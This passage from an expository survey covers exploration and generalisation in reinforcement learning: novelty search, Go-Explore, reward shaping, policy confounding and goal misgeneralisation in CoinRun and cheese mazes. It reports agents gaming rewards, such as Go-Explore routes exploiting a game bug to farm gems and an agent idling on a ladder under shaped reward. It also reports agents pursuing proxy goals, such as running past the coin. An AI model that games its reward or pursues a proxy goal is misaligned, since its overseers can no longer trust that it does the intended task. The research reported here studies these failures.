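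Qu and colleagues found a different problem in language models, where adding an entropy bonus made the model's word choices increasingly random. The model solved no more of the hard problems than it did with ordinary training, since random word choices seldom produce a correct solution. Strong entropy bonuses do rescue learning in some of the simpler reasoning tasks discussed later.

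## Deceptive mazes and games: novelty search, archives and reward shaping

An entropy bonus makes a learner's actions more random but doesn't direct them. If reward leads into a dead end, getting out may take hundreds of well-chosen steps that earn less reward than staying put, and random actions almost never produce such a sequence. In experiments with evolving robots, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley stopped rewarding progress towards the goal and instead rewarded robots for ending up somewhere new.

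### The hard maze

Lehman and Stanley's simulated robot has to drive through a two-dimensional maze within a time limit. It senses the distance to the nearest obstacle in six directions and the rough direction of the goal. A small neural network turns these readings into steering. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT changes the network's weights and gradually adds neurons and connections.

The obvious score is a constant minus the distance between the robot's final position and the goal. In the hard maze, this score is deceptive, because dead ends lead close to the goal while the real route first passes through areas much farther away. If the constant is 300, a robot that stops in a dead end 40 units from the goal scores 260, while one that stops halfway along the real route, 200 units away, scores only 100. Selection therefore favours the robot in the dead end.

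Novelty search keeps the evolutionary algorithm and replaces the score. It needs a description of each robot's behaviour, and Lehman and Stanley used the robot's final position. The novelty of a behaviour x, in the notation of Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, is its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

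The neighbours μ come from the current population and an archive of earlier behaviours. With k = 3, the first robot to enter a dead end might have neighbours 30, 40 and 50 units away, which gives it a score of 40. Once many robots have ended there, the three nearest may be 1, 2 and 3 units away, and the score drops to 2. A robot that stops in an empty corridor now scores higher, however far it is from the goal.

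Each generation follows the same steps:

1. Run every robot and record where it ends.
2. Compute its novelty against the population and the archive.
3. Add the behaviour to the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold.
4. Breed the next generation from the most novel robots.

The search stops when a robot happens to reach the goal. Lehman and Stanley ran it 40 times on each of two mazes and compared it with selection for closeness to the goal and with random selection:

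| Parents selected for | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Nothing (random selection) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal was no better than selecting at random. When novelty search succeeded there, it took about 35,000 evaluations on average. Even in the medium maze, novelty search was three times faster than selecting for closeness.

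Novelty search changes the heights of the landscape but not the policies or which policies are neighbours. The heights also keep changing, because a dead end scores lower as more robots end up there. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley conclude from such results that, in general, the more ambitious an objective is, the less its gradient helps in reaching it.

### What counts as new

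The maze suits novelty search because its walls make a huge number of different networks end at the same few places. Simple behaviors soon stop being new, and reaching new places then requires networks that can steer. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, robots could score as novel by driving off into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, not significantly more than the 2 of 100 solved by selecting for closeness to the goal.

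Novelty search also requires the designer to choose how to describe behaviour. Gomes and colleagues warn that too much detail can send the search into irrelevant variations, while too little can hide important differences. The second problem arose in the hard maze. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39. This description can't distinguish a robot in a dead end from one on the real route if both are equally far from the goal.

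More detail did no harm in the maze, where novelty search still worked when the description contained 200 positions along each robot's path. But detail was a serious problem when Jundt and Helmuth (2019) evolved short computer programs in *Comparing and Combining Lexicase Selection and Novelty Search*. They described each program by its outputs on at least 100 test inputs, which they say gives a program too many ways to be novel without being good. Within 300 generations, novelty search solved two of nine problems, one of them in only one run out of 100. Ordinary selection for low total error solved six at least once.

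Jundt and Helmuth found novelty more useful as a supplement to lexicase selection, which picks parents by comparing programs on one test case at a time, in random order. They added a novelty score for each test case to the list of comparisons. Over 1,000 generations, the combination did significantly better than plain lexicase selection on five of ten problems and worse on one. On a problem that involved comparing string lengths, it succeeded in 39 of 100 runs, compared with 9 for plain lexicase selection.

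Novelty search may also have its own traps. *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search* (Gašperov and Đurasević, 2023) describes networks that behave very differently from their neighbours, which all behave like one another. Such a network looks novel, so the search selects it, but its offspring add little variety. Gašperov and Đurasević suspect that these networks hinder novelty search much as local optima hinder a search for reward.

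### Mixing novelty with reward

Novelty search does not reward improving a solution once it has been found. Quality diversity algorithms therefore look for a collection of good solutions that differ from each other. The best-known example, MAP-Elites, divides the range of behaviours into cells and keeps the highest-scoring solution in each cell. A mediocre solution survives if no better one falls in the same cell, so it can serve as a stepping stone to other solutions.

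Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, brought these ideas to large networks trained with evolution strategies. Conti and colleagues gave each noisy copy of a network the score

wf + (1 − w)N,

where f is its reward and N its novelty, both converted to ranks so that their scales match. Setting w = 1 gives ordinary evolution strategies, w = 0 gives pure novelty search, and w = ½ gives an equal mix. An adaptive version starts at w = 1, lowers w while reward stalls, and raises it again when reward improves. In the versions with novelty, several networks learned side by side and shared one archive.

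The first test rewarded a simulated humanoid for walking forwards, with a three-sided enclosure just ahead of it. In all ten runs with ordinary evolution strategies, the humanoid walked into the enclosure and stayed there. With the adaptive version, it also walked in at first but found the way out as the weight on novelty grew, and this version ended with the highest reward of the four methods. Without the enclosure, and with reward for walking in any direction, the adaptive version did about as well as ordinary evolution strategies, which beat pure novelty and the equal mix.

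The second test used 12 Atari video games. These are some of the median scores over five runs:

| Game | Reward only | Novelty only | Equal mix | Adaptive mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 960 | 1,045 | 2,330 | 960 |
| Frostbite | 367 | 250 | 2,979 | 3,785 |
| Alien | 3,284 | 1,125 | 2,186 | 4,846 |
| Zaxxon | 9,885 | 1,762 | 6,723 | 7,303 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine with a limited supply of air. The agent trained on reward alone learned a myopic heuristic. It dived to the bottom, shot fish and never came up to breathe. Surfacing means giving up points for a while, but it allows a much longer game. Agents trained on novelty alone learned to surface in all five runs, although they did not shoot well. The adaptive version stayed stuck because it changed the weight w by only 0.05 every 50 generations in a 200-generation run. When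 Conti and colleagues let w change every 10 generations, the adaptive version did as well as the equal mix of reward and novelty.

The equal mix beat reward alone in all five games where reward alone had stalled early. It did worse in six of the other seven, and in the seventh, Montezuma's Revenge, no method scored. Exploration therefore lowers scores where there is no trap to escape. Novelty search also had a generous description of behaviour in these experiments, the full contents of the console's memory at every step.

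### Games designed to mislead

Policy gradient agents fall into similar traps. In *“Superstition” in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) trained five A2C agents on each of four small games whose rewards lead away from the best strategy. They compared these agents with six planning programs, which could simulate the game but had only 40 milliseconds to choose each move.

In DeceptiCoins, the agent chooses between two paths and can't turn back. One has coins right at the start, and the other has more coins farther away. A2C found the better path on the smallest level and took several times longer to find it on the next. On the largest level, it converged on the path with the nearby coins and scored 2 points, while the best planner scored 4.

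In the game Flower, a seed is worth nothing when it appears but grows into a flower worth up to 10 points. The agents learned a circuit through all the flowers, but they became so fast at it that they returned before the flowers had grown, and their scores fell. They averaged 229 points, compared with 605 for the best planner.

In Invest, the agent can hand over points to one of three bankers and get more back later:

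| Banker | Takes | Returns | Delay in time steps | Profit per time step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 | 5 | 30 | 0.07 |
| Red | 7 | 15 | 60 | 0.13 |
| Blue | 5 | 10 | 90 | 0.06 |

Untrained agents bumped into all three bankers by accident and scored fairly well. Training then taught them to avoid the immediate loss, so they stopped using the blue banker, then the red one, and finally the green one. Later, all five agents rediscovered the green banker. They invested, ran to the far side of the board, and came back when the banker reappeared. Crossing the board took about as long as the delay, so reaching the far side predicted the payment. Waiting next to the banker would have let them reinvest sooner.

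This habit is a good example of a heuristic built on an incidental cue. The agents had found a signal that predicted a delayed reward, but walking had no effect on the reward. Bontrager and colleagues suggest that a larger board might have let the agents learn the longer delays too.

None of the planners did well on every game either. The one that scored highest on Invest, with 190 points to A2C's 70, collected only 2 points on the largest DeceptiCoins level. A planner that can simulate the rules can still be deceived if it can look only a short way ahead.

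### Returning before exploring

Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall were long the standard examples of Atari games where reinforcement learning fails. In Montezuma's Revenge, hundreds of precise actions may separate one reward from the next. Pitfall has only 32 positive rewards in 255 rooms, and many actions lose the player a few points. Agents therefore learned to stand still or pace back and forth near the start, much as the agents in MysteryPath learned to wait on safe cells.

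The usual remedy was a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, give two reasons it may fail. The first, which they call detachment, happens because the bonus runs out as places become familiar. Suppose an agent explores half of a maze to the west and then, by chance, starts on a maze to the east. By the time it finishes the eastern maze, the path back to where it stopped in the west no longer earns a bonus, and the agent may have forgotten how to get there.

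The second, derailment, arises because agents add random actions throughout an episode. If a frontier is 200 precise actions away and each action has a 5% chance of going wrong, the agent reaches it in about one attempt in 28,000.

Go-Explore deals with both problems by keeping an archive of places and ways to reach them. It groups similar game screens into cells by shrinking each screen to an 11-by-8-pixel grey image with a few brightness levels. In each round, it picks a cell from the archive, favouring cells that it has rarely visited or that recently led to new ones. It returns to that cell without exploring, by restoring a saved game state, and then takes random actions for 100 steps, usually repeating the previous action so that it moves in a consistent direction. It adds any new cell to the archive, along with the actions that led to it. If it reaches a known cell with a higher score,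 or with the same score in fewer steps, it replaces the old record.

Suppose a route has ten stages, and random actions complete each stage in one of every 100 attempts on average. The probability of completing all ten in a single attempt is 10⁻²⁰. If the search can save its position after every stage and return to the latest one before each attempt, it needs about 1,000 attempts. In practice it also spends attempts on other cells, but the total grows with the sum of the attempts each stage needs rather than their product.

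The archive also lets the search cross a region of low reward. The algorithm compares scores only within a cell, so in Pitfall a distant room stays in the archive even if the agent lost points getting there.

This phase produces a list of button presses, which fails as soon as the game's timing changes. Go-Explore therefore trains a neural network in a second phase, with random disturbances switched on. The network starts near the end of a recorded route and learns to finish from there. The starting point then moves back gradually until the network can play from the beginning. This curriculum resembles the earlier one that gave the agent the key. Training succeeded in only 40% of attempts with one recorded route, but in all five attempts with ten routes at once.

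Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, report these mean scores for an improved version:

| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier algorithm | 11,618 | 0 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Go-Explore with shrunken screens | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore with hand-chosen features | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| The same features, without restoring saved states | 97,728 | 20,093 |

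The hand-chosen features were the agent's position and room, plus its keys and level in Montezuma's Revenge. They raised the score about 40-fold in that game and 15-fold in Pitfall, so how one defines a new place matters as much here as in novelty search.

Many researchers objected that an agent in the real world can't reload a saved state. The last row shows a version that avoids this problem by training a network to travel back to a chosen cell by its own actions. This version scored far lower than the one with saved states but much higher than earlier algorithms. The network could also explore with skills it had already learned, and it eventually discovered more than four times as many cells as random actions did.

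Go-Explore also worked outside video games. A simulated robot arm was rewarded only for picking up an object and putting it on a particular shelf. PPO trained for a billion frames without earning any reward. Using Go-Explore, Ecoffet and colleagues found successful movements for all four shelves with about a fiftieth as much experience, and the trained policies succeeded in 99% of trials.

Thorough exploration also finds faults in the reward. In the 2019 experiments, 57 of 100 runs completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. In 51 of those, the highest-scoring route exploited a bug that held the agent in a treasure room where valuable gems kept appearing. Ecoffet and colleagues had to filter out these routes before training the network.

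### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Another approach is to add intermediate rewards that guide the agent towards the goal. A careless addition changes which policy is best. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a safe way to do it, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SLOPE*, restate their theorem. Choose any bounded function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to every state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, replace the reward r with

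r̃ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The reason this is safe becomes clear when we add up the discounted extras over a run:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each positive term cancels the negative term that follows it, leaving only −Φ(s₀). (If episodes end, Φ must be zero in the final state.) The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount and the best policy doesn't change.

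Because potential-based shaping shifts every policy's return equally, it doesn't change the shape of the reward landscape, and every local optimum stays where it was. A learner that follows the exact policy gradient would be just as stuck in the two-state problem with shaping as without it. Potentials help learners that don't have exact returns, such as a planner that looks only H steps ahead. For that planner, the shaped rewards add up to the ordinary rewards plus γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀), so the potential acts as an estimate of the rewards beyond its horizon.

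How much shaping helps depends on how well Φ estimates the value of each state. If Φ is the state's value under the best policy, the best action earns a shaped reward of 0 on average and every worse action earns less, so an agent that looks only one step ahead acts optimally. If Φ is closeness to the goal in the hard maze, shaping leads a short-sighted planner into the dead ends, even though the best policy is unchanged.

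### Stopping at the ladder

Rewards shaped by human judgement lack this protection. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* discusses Atari agents that Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 on learned reward functions, which tended to be highly shaped. In Montezuma's Revenge, one such reward left an agent at the top of a ladder.

A small example shows how such a thing can happen. Suppose a ladder is one step from the start, an exit worth 10 points is one step beyond it, and γ is 0.9. One designer pays 2 points for every step that ends on the ladder. Another gives the ladder a potential of 2 and every other state a potential of 0. The returns are:

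| Behaviour | Original reward | Bonus of 2 per step | Potential of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the exit | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| Wait on the ladder forever | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Waiting is the best policy under the bonus. Under the potential, stepping onto the ladder gains 1.8 points, but each step of waiting there loses 0.2, and over time these losses cancel the gain exactly.

Learned rewards can resemble the bonus because people often prefer a move for what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* proves that if people compare single moves this way, and the learning method assumes they are judging only immediate reward, the learned reward can equal the value function plus a constant. Rewarding the agent with that value at every step can make the worst possible policy optimal. The value function is still the ideal potential for reward shaping, where the agent is rewarded only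 for the change in value when it moves between states, not for being in a state.

### Optimistic potentials

The ideal potential is unknown until the agent has solved the task, so Li and colleagues update the potential during training. Their method, SLOPE, is for agents that learn a model of their environment and its rewards, then plan with it. When almost every attempt gets no reward, the model learns to predict zero reward everywhere, which gives the planner no guidance. SLOPE uses the agent's current value estimates as the potential and trains the reward model to predict the shaped reward. The potential changes slowly, and shaping with any fixed version of it does not change the best policy.

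Early estimates have a similar problem because the many failures obscure the rare successes. SLOPE therefore penalises underestimates more than overestimates, with weights of τ and 1 − τ respectively. If one attempt in ten succeeds and earns 1 point, equal weights give an estimate of 0.10. Setting τ to 0.55, which worked best, raises the estimate to about 0.12. Setting τ to 0.9 would raise it to 0.50, which may explain why strong optimism made the results worse.

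SLOPE also learned three tasks on a real robot arm from scratch, with a reward only for success. After about an hour, it pressed a button in all 20 trials and succeeded in 65% of trials at both pushing a cube and grasping one. The best of the three other methods succeeded in 15% of trials at pushing and 35% at grasping. In simulation, removing the potential and the optimism caused a severe drop in performance, so the gains did not come mainly from SLOPE's other training changes.

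In these 2026 experiments, Li and colleagues also tested three modern exploration bonuses by adding each to the same base agent. One rewarded unfamiliar states, and two rewarded states where the agent's own predictions disagreed. On a task of picking up and placing an object, two of the three helped considerably, though they needed more experience than SLOPE. On a task of inserting a peg into a hole, all three did worse than the agent without a bonus, while SLOPE succeeded about 90% of the time. Inserting a peg allows only a narrow range of movements, and most unfamiliar movements lead away from that range. All the agents started from the same demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't show how SLOPE would do without examples of success.

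### Solving a task without a model of it

An agent can escape every trap in a task without having a global model of it. The first phase of Go-Explore, for example, trains no neural network. It solves Montezuma's Revenge with a memorised route, like the eight memorised moves on Jueng's grid but much longer.

The second phase produces a network that responds to the screen. Its tests did measure robustness, since the game started after a random delay and sometimes repeated the agent's previous action. But the rooms, keys and enemies were the same as in training, so a high score is weak evidence of how the agent would do in a new building. To avoid this problem, Bontrager and colleagues scattered the mints at random in their mint-collecting game. With a fixed layout, the agent would have memorized a perfect path.

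Jundt and Helmuth measured generalisation by testing each evolved program on unseen inputs. On a problem that requires replacing every negative number in a list with zero, 98 of 100 runs combining lexicase selection with novelty found a program that passed all the training cases, but only 83 of those programs also passed the new ones. The combination still generalised significantly better than plain lexicase selection on five problems and worse on one. They suspect that selecting on errors alone more often rewards programs that memorise individual cases, but they did not test this. Exploration can also improve generalisation in some reinforcement learning tasks, and an adversary that chooses the training levels can expose heuristics that a fixed maze never would.

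## The frozen T-maze: habits an optimal policy creates

Novelty search and Go-Explore help learners that could be earning more reward. But an agent can earn the maximum reward in training and still depend on a heuristic, because its own behaviour no longer leads to situations where the heuristic fails. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows how this happens in a small maze.

### A signal the agent can forget

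The agent starts at the left end of the maze, where it sees a green or purple signal, and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the right end. It gains 1 point for reaching the correct goal, loses 1 for reaching the wrong one, and loses 0.1 for every step. The agent always sees its location but sees the signal only at the start. Its network also receives recent observations, so the agent can still use the signal when it gets near the goals.

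Agents trained with PPO settled on the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. From then on, they could ignore the signal after the first move and choose the goal based on their position.

In the test version, a patch of ice in the middle moves the agent from the upper path to the lower one, or vice versa. An agent that saw green and slipped to the lower path heads for the purple goal and loses a point instead of gaining one. The agents' return on the icy maze rose early in training, then fell as they committed to their preferred paths.

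Suau and colleagues call this a failure of out-of-trajectory generalisation, meaning the ability to act well on paths that the training environment allows but the agent doesn't normally take. The ice only forces the agent to switch to a path it could always have switched to by itself. They compare it to an office robot that fetches coffee and makes copies. The robot usually reaches the coffee machine through a corridor. When something blocks the corridor, the robot goes through the printer room and comes back with copies, because in training it entered that room only when someone wanted copies.

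The maze agents had used the signal earlier in training. To check this, the researchers swapped the signal in the network's input, kept everything else the same, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the swap had a large effect in the top right cell, near the goals. That effect was weaker by 30,000 steps and gone by 100,000, while the effect in the starting cell kept growing. The agents had moved from a more general policy to a narrower one without losing any training reward.

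### Enough information everywhere, or only on the usual path

A state representation keeps some of the variables that describe a situation and drops the rest. It is Markov if, in every state and for every action, the variables it keeps are enough to predict the reward and their own values at the next step. In the maze, the signal and the current location together are enough, but location alone is not, because an agent beside the green goal may have seen either colour.

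A representation is π-Markov if it meets the same conditions in the states that a policy π visits, for the actions that π takes there. Consider an agent that is about to enter the green goal:

| Signal at the start | Reward for entering the green goal | Does the optimal policy with separate paths get here? |
|---|---|---|
| Green | +1 | Yes |
| Purple | −1 | No |

Predicting the reward in both rows requires the signal. If only the first row ever occurs, the reward is always +1 and the signal doesn't help predict it. A π-Markov representation never needs more variables than a Markov one, because a representation that works in every state also works in the states the policy visits. It can use fewer, and for an agent that never moves it needs none.

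The agent's policy creates the correlation between the upper path and the green signal, because the agent looks at the signal when it chooses a path. If its first move were random, both colours would be equally likely on each path. Suau and colleagues therefore call the effect policy confounding. In statistics, a confounder is an influence that makes two things occur together even though neither causes the other.

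Suau and colleagues formally test for confounding by comparing observing an agent at a location with placing it there. An agent that walks to the green goal under the optimal policy always earns 1 point. If someone placed the agent at that goal regardless of the signal, it would earn 1 or lose 1, which averages zero if the colours are equally common. They prove that whenever a π-Markov representation contains only some of the variables in a minimal Markov representation, the policy has confounded it.

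The incentive to remember the signal disappears as more of the agent's trips along the upper path follow a green signal. Suppose a fraction q of those trips do. At the end of the path, an agent that uses the signal gains 1 point, while one that always picks green gains q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 points on average. Using the signal therefore adds 2(1 − q) points, which is 1 when q = 0.5, 0.02 when q = 0.99, and 0 when q = 1.

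The agent has zero regret in training, so it has no local optimum to escape. Policies that use the signal near the goals lie on the same plateau of best policies as those that ignore it. In experiments with proxy goals, designers put a misleading correlation in the training levels, but here the agent creates the correlation itself by learning the task well.

This kind of forgetting also depends on the neural network. The network shares parameters across combinations of signal and location, so thousands of updates on the usual path can overwrite what it learned elsewhere. In a table of values, visits to one combination don't change the values for the others.

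### A key, a detour and a clock

The same failure occurs in a corridor called Key2Door. The agent picks up a key near the start and carries it to a door at the far end, but it observes only its location. Since it always has the key by the time it nears the door, it can stop checking its memory. When the test starts it near the door without the key, it goes straight to the door.

Such habits can also form when the agent fully observes its state. In Diversion, the agent sees its exact column and row on a grid two rows high. The best route stays in the top row, so the network can ignore which row the agent is in. In the test version, a diversion sign forces the agent into the bottom row, where that information matters.

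A policy can even make an irrelevant variable useful. If the agent always starts in the same place and makes the same moves, it can tell where it is from the time, and so can choose every action by the clock. Suau and colleagues interpret several earlier findings this way. For example, video-game agents used the timer or background clouds as cues, and simulated robots failed when they started from postures their own policies would not produce. Suau and colleagues' own experiments use only small grids, and they leave open how strongly the effect shapes behaviour in realistic tasks.

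### Keeping other paths in the training data

PPO is an on-policy method, so it learns only from the current policy's experience. Off-policy methods, such as DQN, can also learn from the experience of earlier policies. DQN is a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table. It stores experiences in a replay buffer, trains on random samples from it, and discards the oldest when the buffer is full.

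Suau and colleagues compared the two methods and then tried adding randomness. The table shows what happened in the test versions, after agents had learned the original tasks:

| Training | Frozen T-maze | Key2Door | Diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Declines | Declines | Declines |
| DQN, large buffer (100,000 experiences) | Stays optimal | Stays optimal | Stays optimal |
| DQN, small buffer (10,000 experiences) | Declines | Declines | Declines |
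| DQN, small buffer, 10% random actions throughout | Helps | No help | Helps |
| PPO, environment replaces 20% of actions with random ones | Helps | No help | Helps |

A large buffer works because it still holds experiences from before the agent settled on one path. But it uses more memory, and a long enough training run will push those experiences out of any buffer of fixed size.

Old data can also introduce confounding. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this can happen when a learner trains on short segments cut from longer histories. If the policy that collected the data depended on an earlier action that the segment leaves out, that action can influence both the later actions and the rewards. The learner may then credit the later actions with rewards they did not cause.

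Random actions probably failed in Key2Door because they seldom take an agent to the door without the key. In a later two-action version of the corridor, an agent that makes the correct move 90% of the time has the key on about 99.9% of its visits to the cell before the door, because it would have to make a long series of mistakes to get there without it.

Randomness can also cause a physical robot to damage itself or its surroundings, and too much of it can change which policy is best. For instance, if a short route runs along a cliff edge, an agent that sometimes moves at random should take a longer one.

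Noise can also slow learning so much that it does more harm than good. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the rules by which Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout move from one state to the next. In many variants, agents trained without noise did better in the noisy game than agents trained in it. This tended to happen when both groups had tried much the same actions in the same states. When their experience differed more, the agents trained with noise tended to do better. Most of these agents used tables rather than neural networks, so the results don't bear on whether noise stops a network from forgetting.

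### Giving routine successes less weight

Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, found that policy gradient methods can avoid the habit without extra randomness, depending on how they weight each sampled action. They can weight it by the expected return Q that follows the action, or by the advantage A = Q − V, where V is the average value of the situation. Subtracting V does not change the gradient on average, but it makes a large difference when each update uses a limited sample.

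Suppose the network's representation Φ keeps only the agent's location. V is then an average over every state with that location, with or without the key. Suau proves that

A(s,a) = (1 − P(s,a | Φ)) × (Q(s,a) − Q̃).

Here P(s,a | Φ) is the probability of being in state s and taking action a, given what the representation keeps. Q̃ is the average return of the other state-action pairs that the representation groups with (s,a). The more routine a pair is, the closer the first factor gets to zero.

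Suau's version of Key2Door shows the agent whether it has the key. Opening the door earns 1 point with the key and nothing without it. For an agent in the cell before the door, the weights are:

| Action | Return | Advantage if the agent acts at random | Advantage if it picks the best action 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the door with the key | 1 | 0.305 | 0.006 |
| Goes to the door without the key | 0 | −0.695 | −0.994 |

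With returns as weights, each routine success trains the network to go to the door, while a failure without the key has a weight of zero and so doesn't change the network. With advantages as weights, a routine success barely changes the network, but a rare failure counts almost fully against going to the door.

In all three environments, PPO agents trained on advantages did well on and off their usual paths, while those trained on returns did poorly off theirs. REINFORCE, a simpler policy gradient method, gave similar results. In the T-maze, the agents trained on advantages kept using the signal throughout the maze. They also kept varying their routes, which would itself weaken the link between location and signal.

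The PPO agents in the 2023 experiments also used advantages but still formed the habit. Suau suspected the cause was a common default setting that normalises the advantages in each batch to a standard scale. If nearly every sample is a routine success with a tiny advantage, normalisation makes those advantages large again. In Key2Door, agents trained with normalisation failed the test, while those trained without it passed.

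Turning off normalisation requires no additional experience, but it removes a safeguard against updates of very uneven size. Larger batches require more experience per update. They partly helped agents trained on returns in Key2Door and Diversion, but made little difference in the T-maze. Suau presents the advantage function as a way to reduce policy confounding, without guaranteeing that it will, and tested it only in these three environments. The advantage function also cannot add situations that are missing from the data.

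### Exploring after the task is solved

An agent may also do badly off its usual path because it never learned about the rest of the environment. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) isolated this cause by using tabular agents, which have no shared parameters that could cause forgetting. Training episodes always started in one corner of a five-by-five grid, with the goal in an adjacent corner, and test episodes started in a different corner.

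One group mostly took the action with the highest estimated value and sometimes acted at random. The other chose the action with the highest

Q(s,a) + c√(ln t / N(s,a)),

where t is the number of steps so far, N(s,a) counts how often the agent has tried the action in that state, and c sets the strength of exploration. The second term is large for neglected actions. Both groups soon solved the training task perfectly. From the new corner, the second group reliably found the best route, while the first did worse and varied widely between runs.

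For larger tasks, Jiang and colleagues trained several value estimators on top of a shared network and favoured actions on which the estimators disagreed. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, the method's median score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the algorithm it builds on. Some of that gain may come from learning the training levels better. The extra estimators also require more computation.

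Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) made a cleaner comparison in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained DQN agents from 40 starting situations in a grid of four connected rooms, with a replay buffer large enough to keep every experience. They varied how long random exploration took to fade out, from 50,000 to 500,000 steps. Agents that explored for longer earned almost the same return in training, but they learned the best action in more of the states they could reach and did better from new starting points.

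A policy that is optimal in every state reachable during training must succeed on a test that begins in one of those states, as the frozen T-maze test does. This guarantee doesn't cover rooms with doorways in new places, because no actions in training could lead to them, but longer exploration helped there too.

Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, offer an explanation based on a cross-shaped grid. The agent starts at the end of one of four arms and has to move to the centre. In training, each starting arm has its own background colour, so on the best paths the colour perfectly predicts the right move. PPO agents solved all four versions but did not reliably succeed with a new colour. If the agent also visits the other arms in each version, every colour appears with every move, so colour no longer predicts the right one.

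More exploration can also introduce new false correlations, because an agent that reaches a state but rarely follows its best policy from there may be fitting poor value estimates for that state. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore developed Explore-Go, which begins each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps. The agent then tries to solve the task from wherever it ends up, and learns only from this second part of the episode.

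In the four-room grid, Explore-Go improved DQN and PPO on layouts with new doorways. A DQN agent that kept exploring throughout training covered more of the environment than the one with Explore-Go, but its value estimates were less accurate and it generalised less well. In a first-person labyrinth with four goal positions in training and 14 in testing, Explore-Go improved test performance, while training performance stayed about the same.

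Explore-Go discards the exploratory steps when it trains the main agent, and PPO's training performance in the four-room grid was lower with it. Combining it with PPO also requires training a second agent to explore well, which is difficult in complex games. *Explore-Go* (2024), an earlier paper on the method, used such an agent on Procgen because random actions were unlikely to reach varied states quickly, but it suggests that the agent may not have performed very well.

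## Cheese in the corner: a proxy goal that earns almost full reward

In the frozen T-maze, the agent's own habits created the correlation that later misled it. Training levels can also contain such a correlation from the start, for instance when their designer always puts the reward in the same place. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on such levels and found that they became skilled at reaching the wrong place.

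### Running past the coin

In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin, which ends the episode. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Everything else varied from level to level, so the agent could not memorise a series of moves. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

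They call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent stays capable in an unfamiliar situation but acts as if it were pursuing a different goal from the one that earned reward in training. The apparent goal, here "move right", is a proxy goal, because in training it leads to much the same behaviour as the real one. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent gets stuck, dies or does nothing sensible. The memorised route on Jueng's grid is closer to a capability failure, since that agent walks into a pit as soon as the pit moves.

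To make the distinction precise, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's path across a small grid. The first was that the agent was heading for some square, and the second was that it was following an arbitrary rule with no goal. The first explanation had a probability above 99.9% for an agent that walked to where the goal used to be, and 7% for an agent that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere. The calculation needs a list of possible goals, which is hard to write down for a large environment.

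The CoinRun agent therefore has a general skill for crossing levels it has never seen, but it chooses its destination by a myopic heuristic based on an incidental cue. The cue does not fully explain the agent's behavior, because it missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that treated the coin as invisible.

Different parts of the agent also learned different proxies. PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, alongside a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and a coin's presence had no discernible effect on them. When the experimenters let the agent pass through the wall, it did so all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate peaked just in front of the wall. The actor had learned to move right while the critic had learned to value the wall, so predicting the agent's behavior from the critic's estimates would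 have given the wrong answer.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The problem was harder to fix in a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, which in training always lay in the upper right corner. When Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

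### Levels that tell two goals apart

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built a similar maze to find out how rare the informative levels can be. A mouse starts at a random place on a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls and earns 1 point for reaching the cheese. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so going to the corner is a proxy for going to the cheese.

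They sort levels by whether the proxy can lead the agent astray:

- In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. A level with the cheese in the corner is one example.
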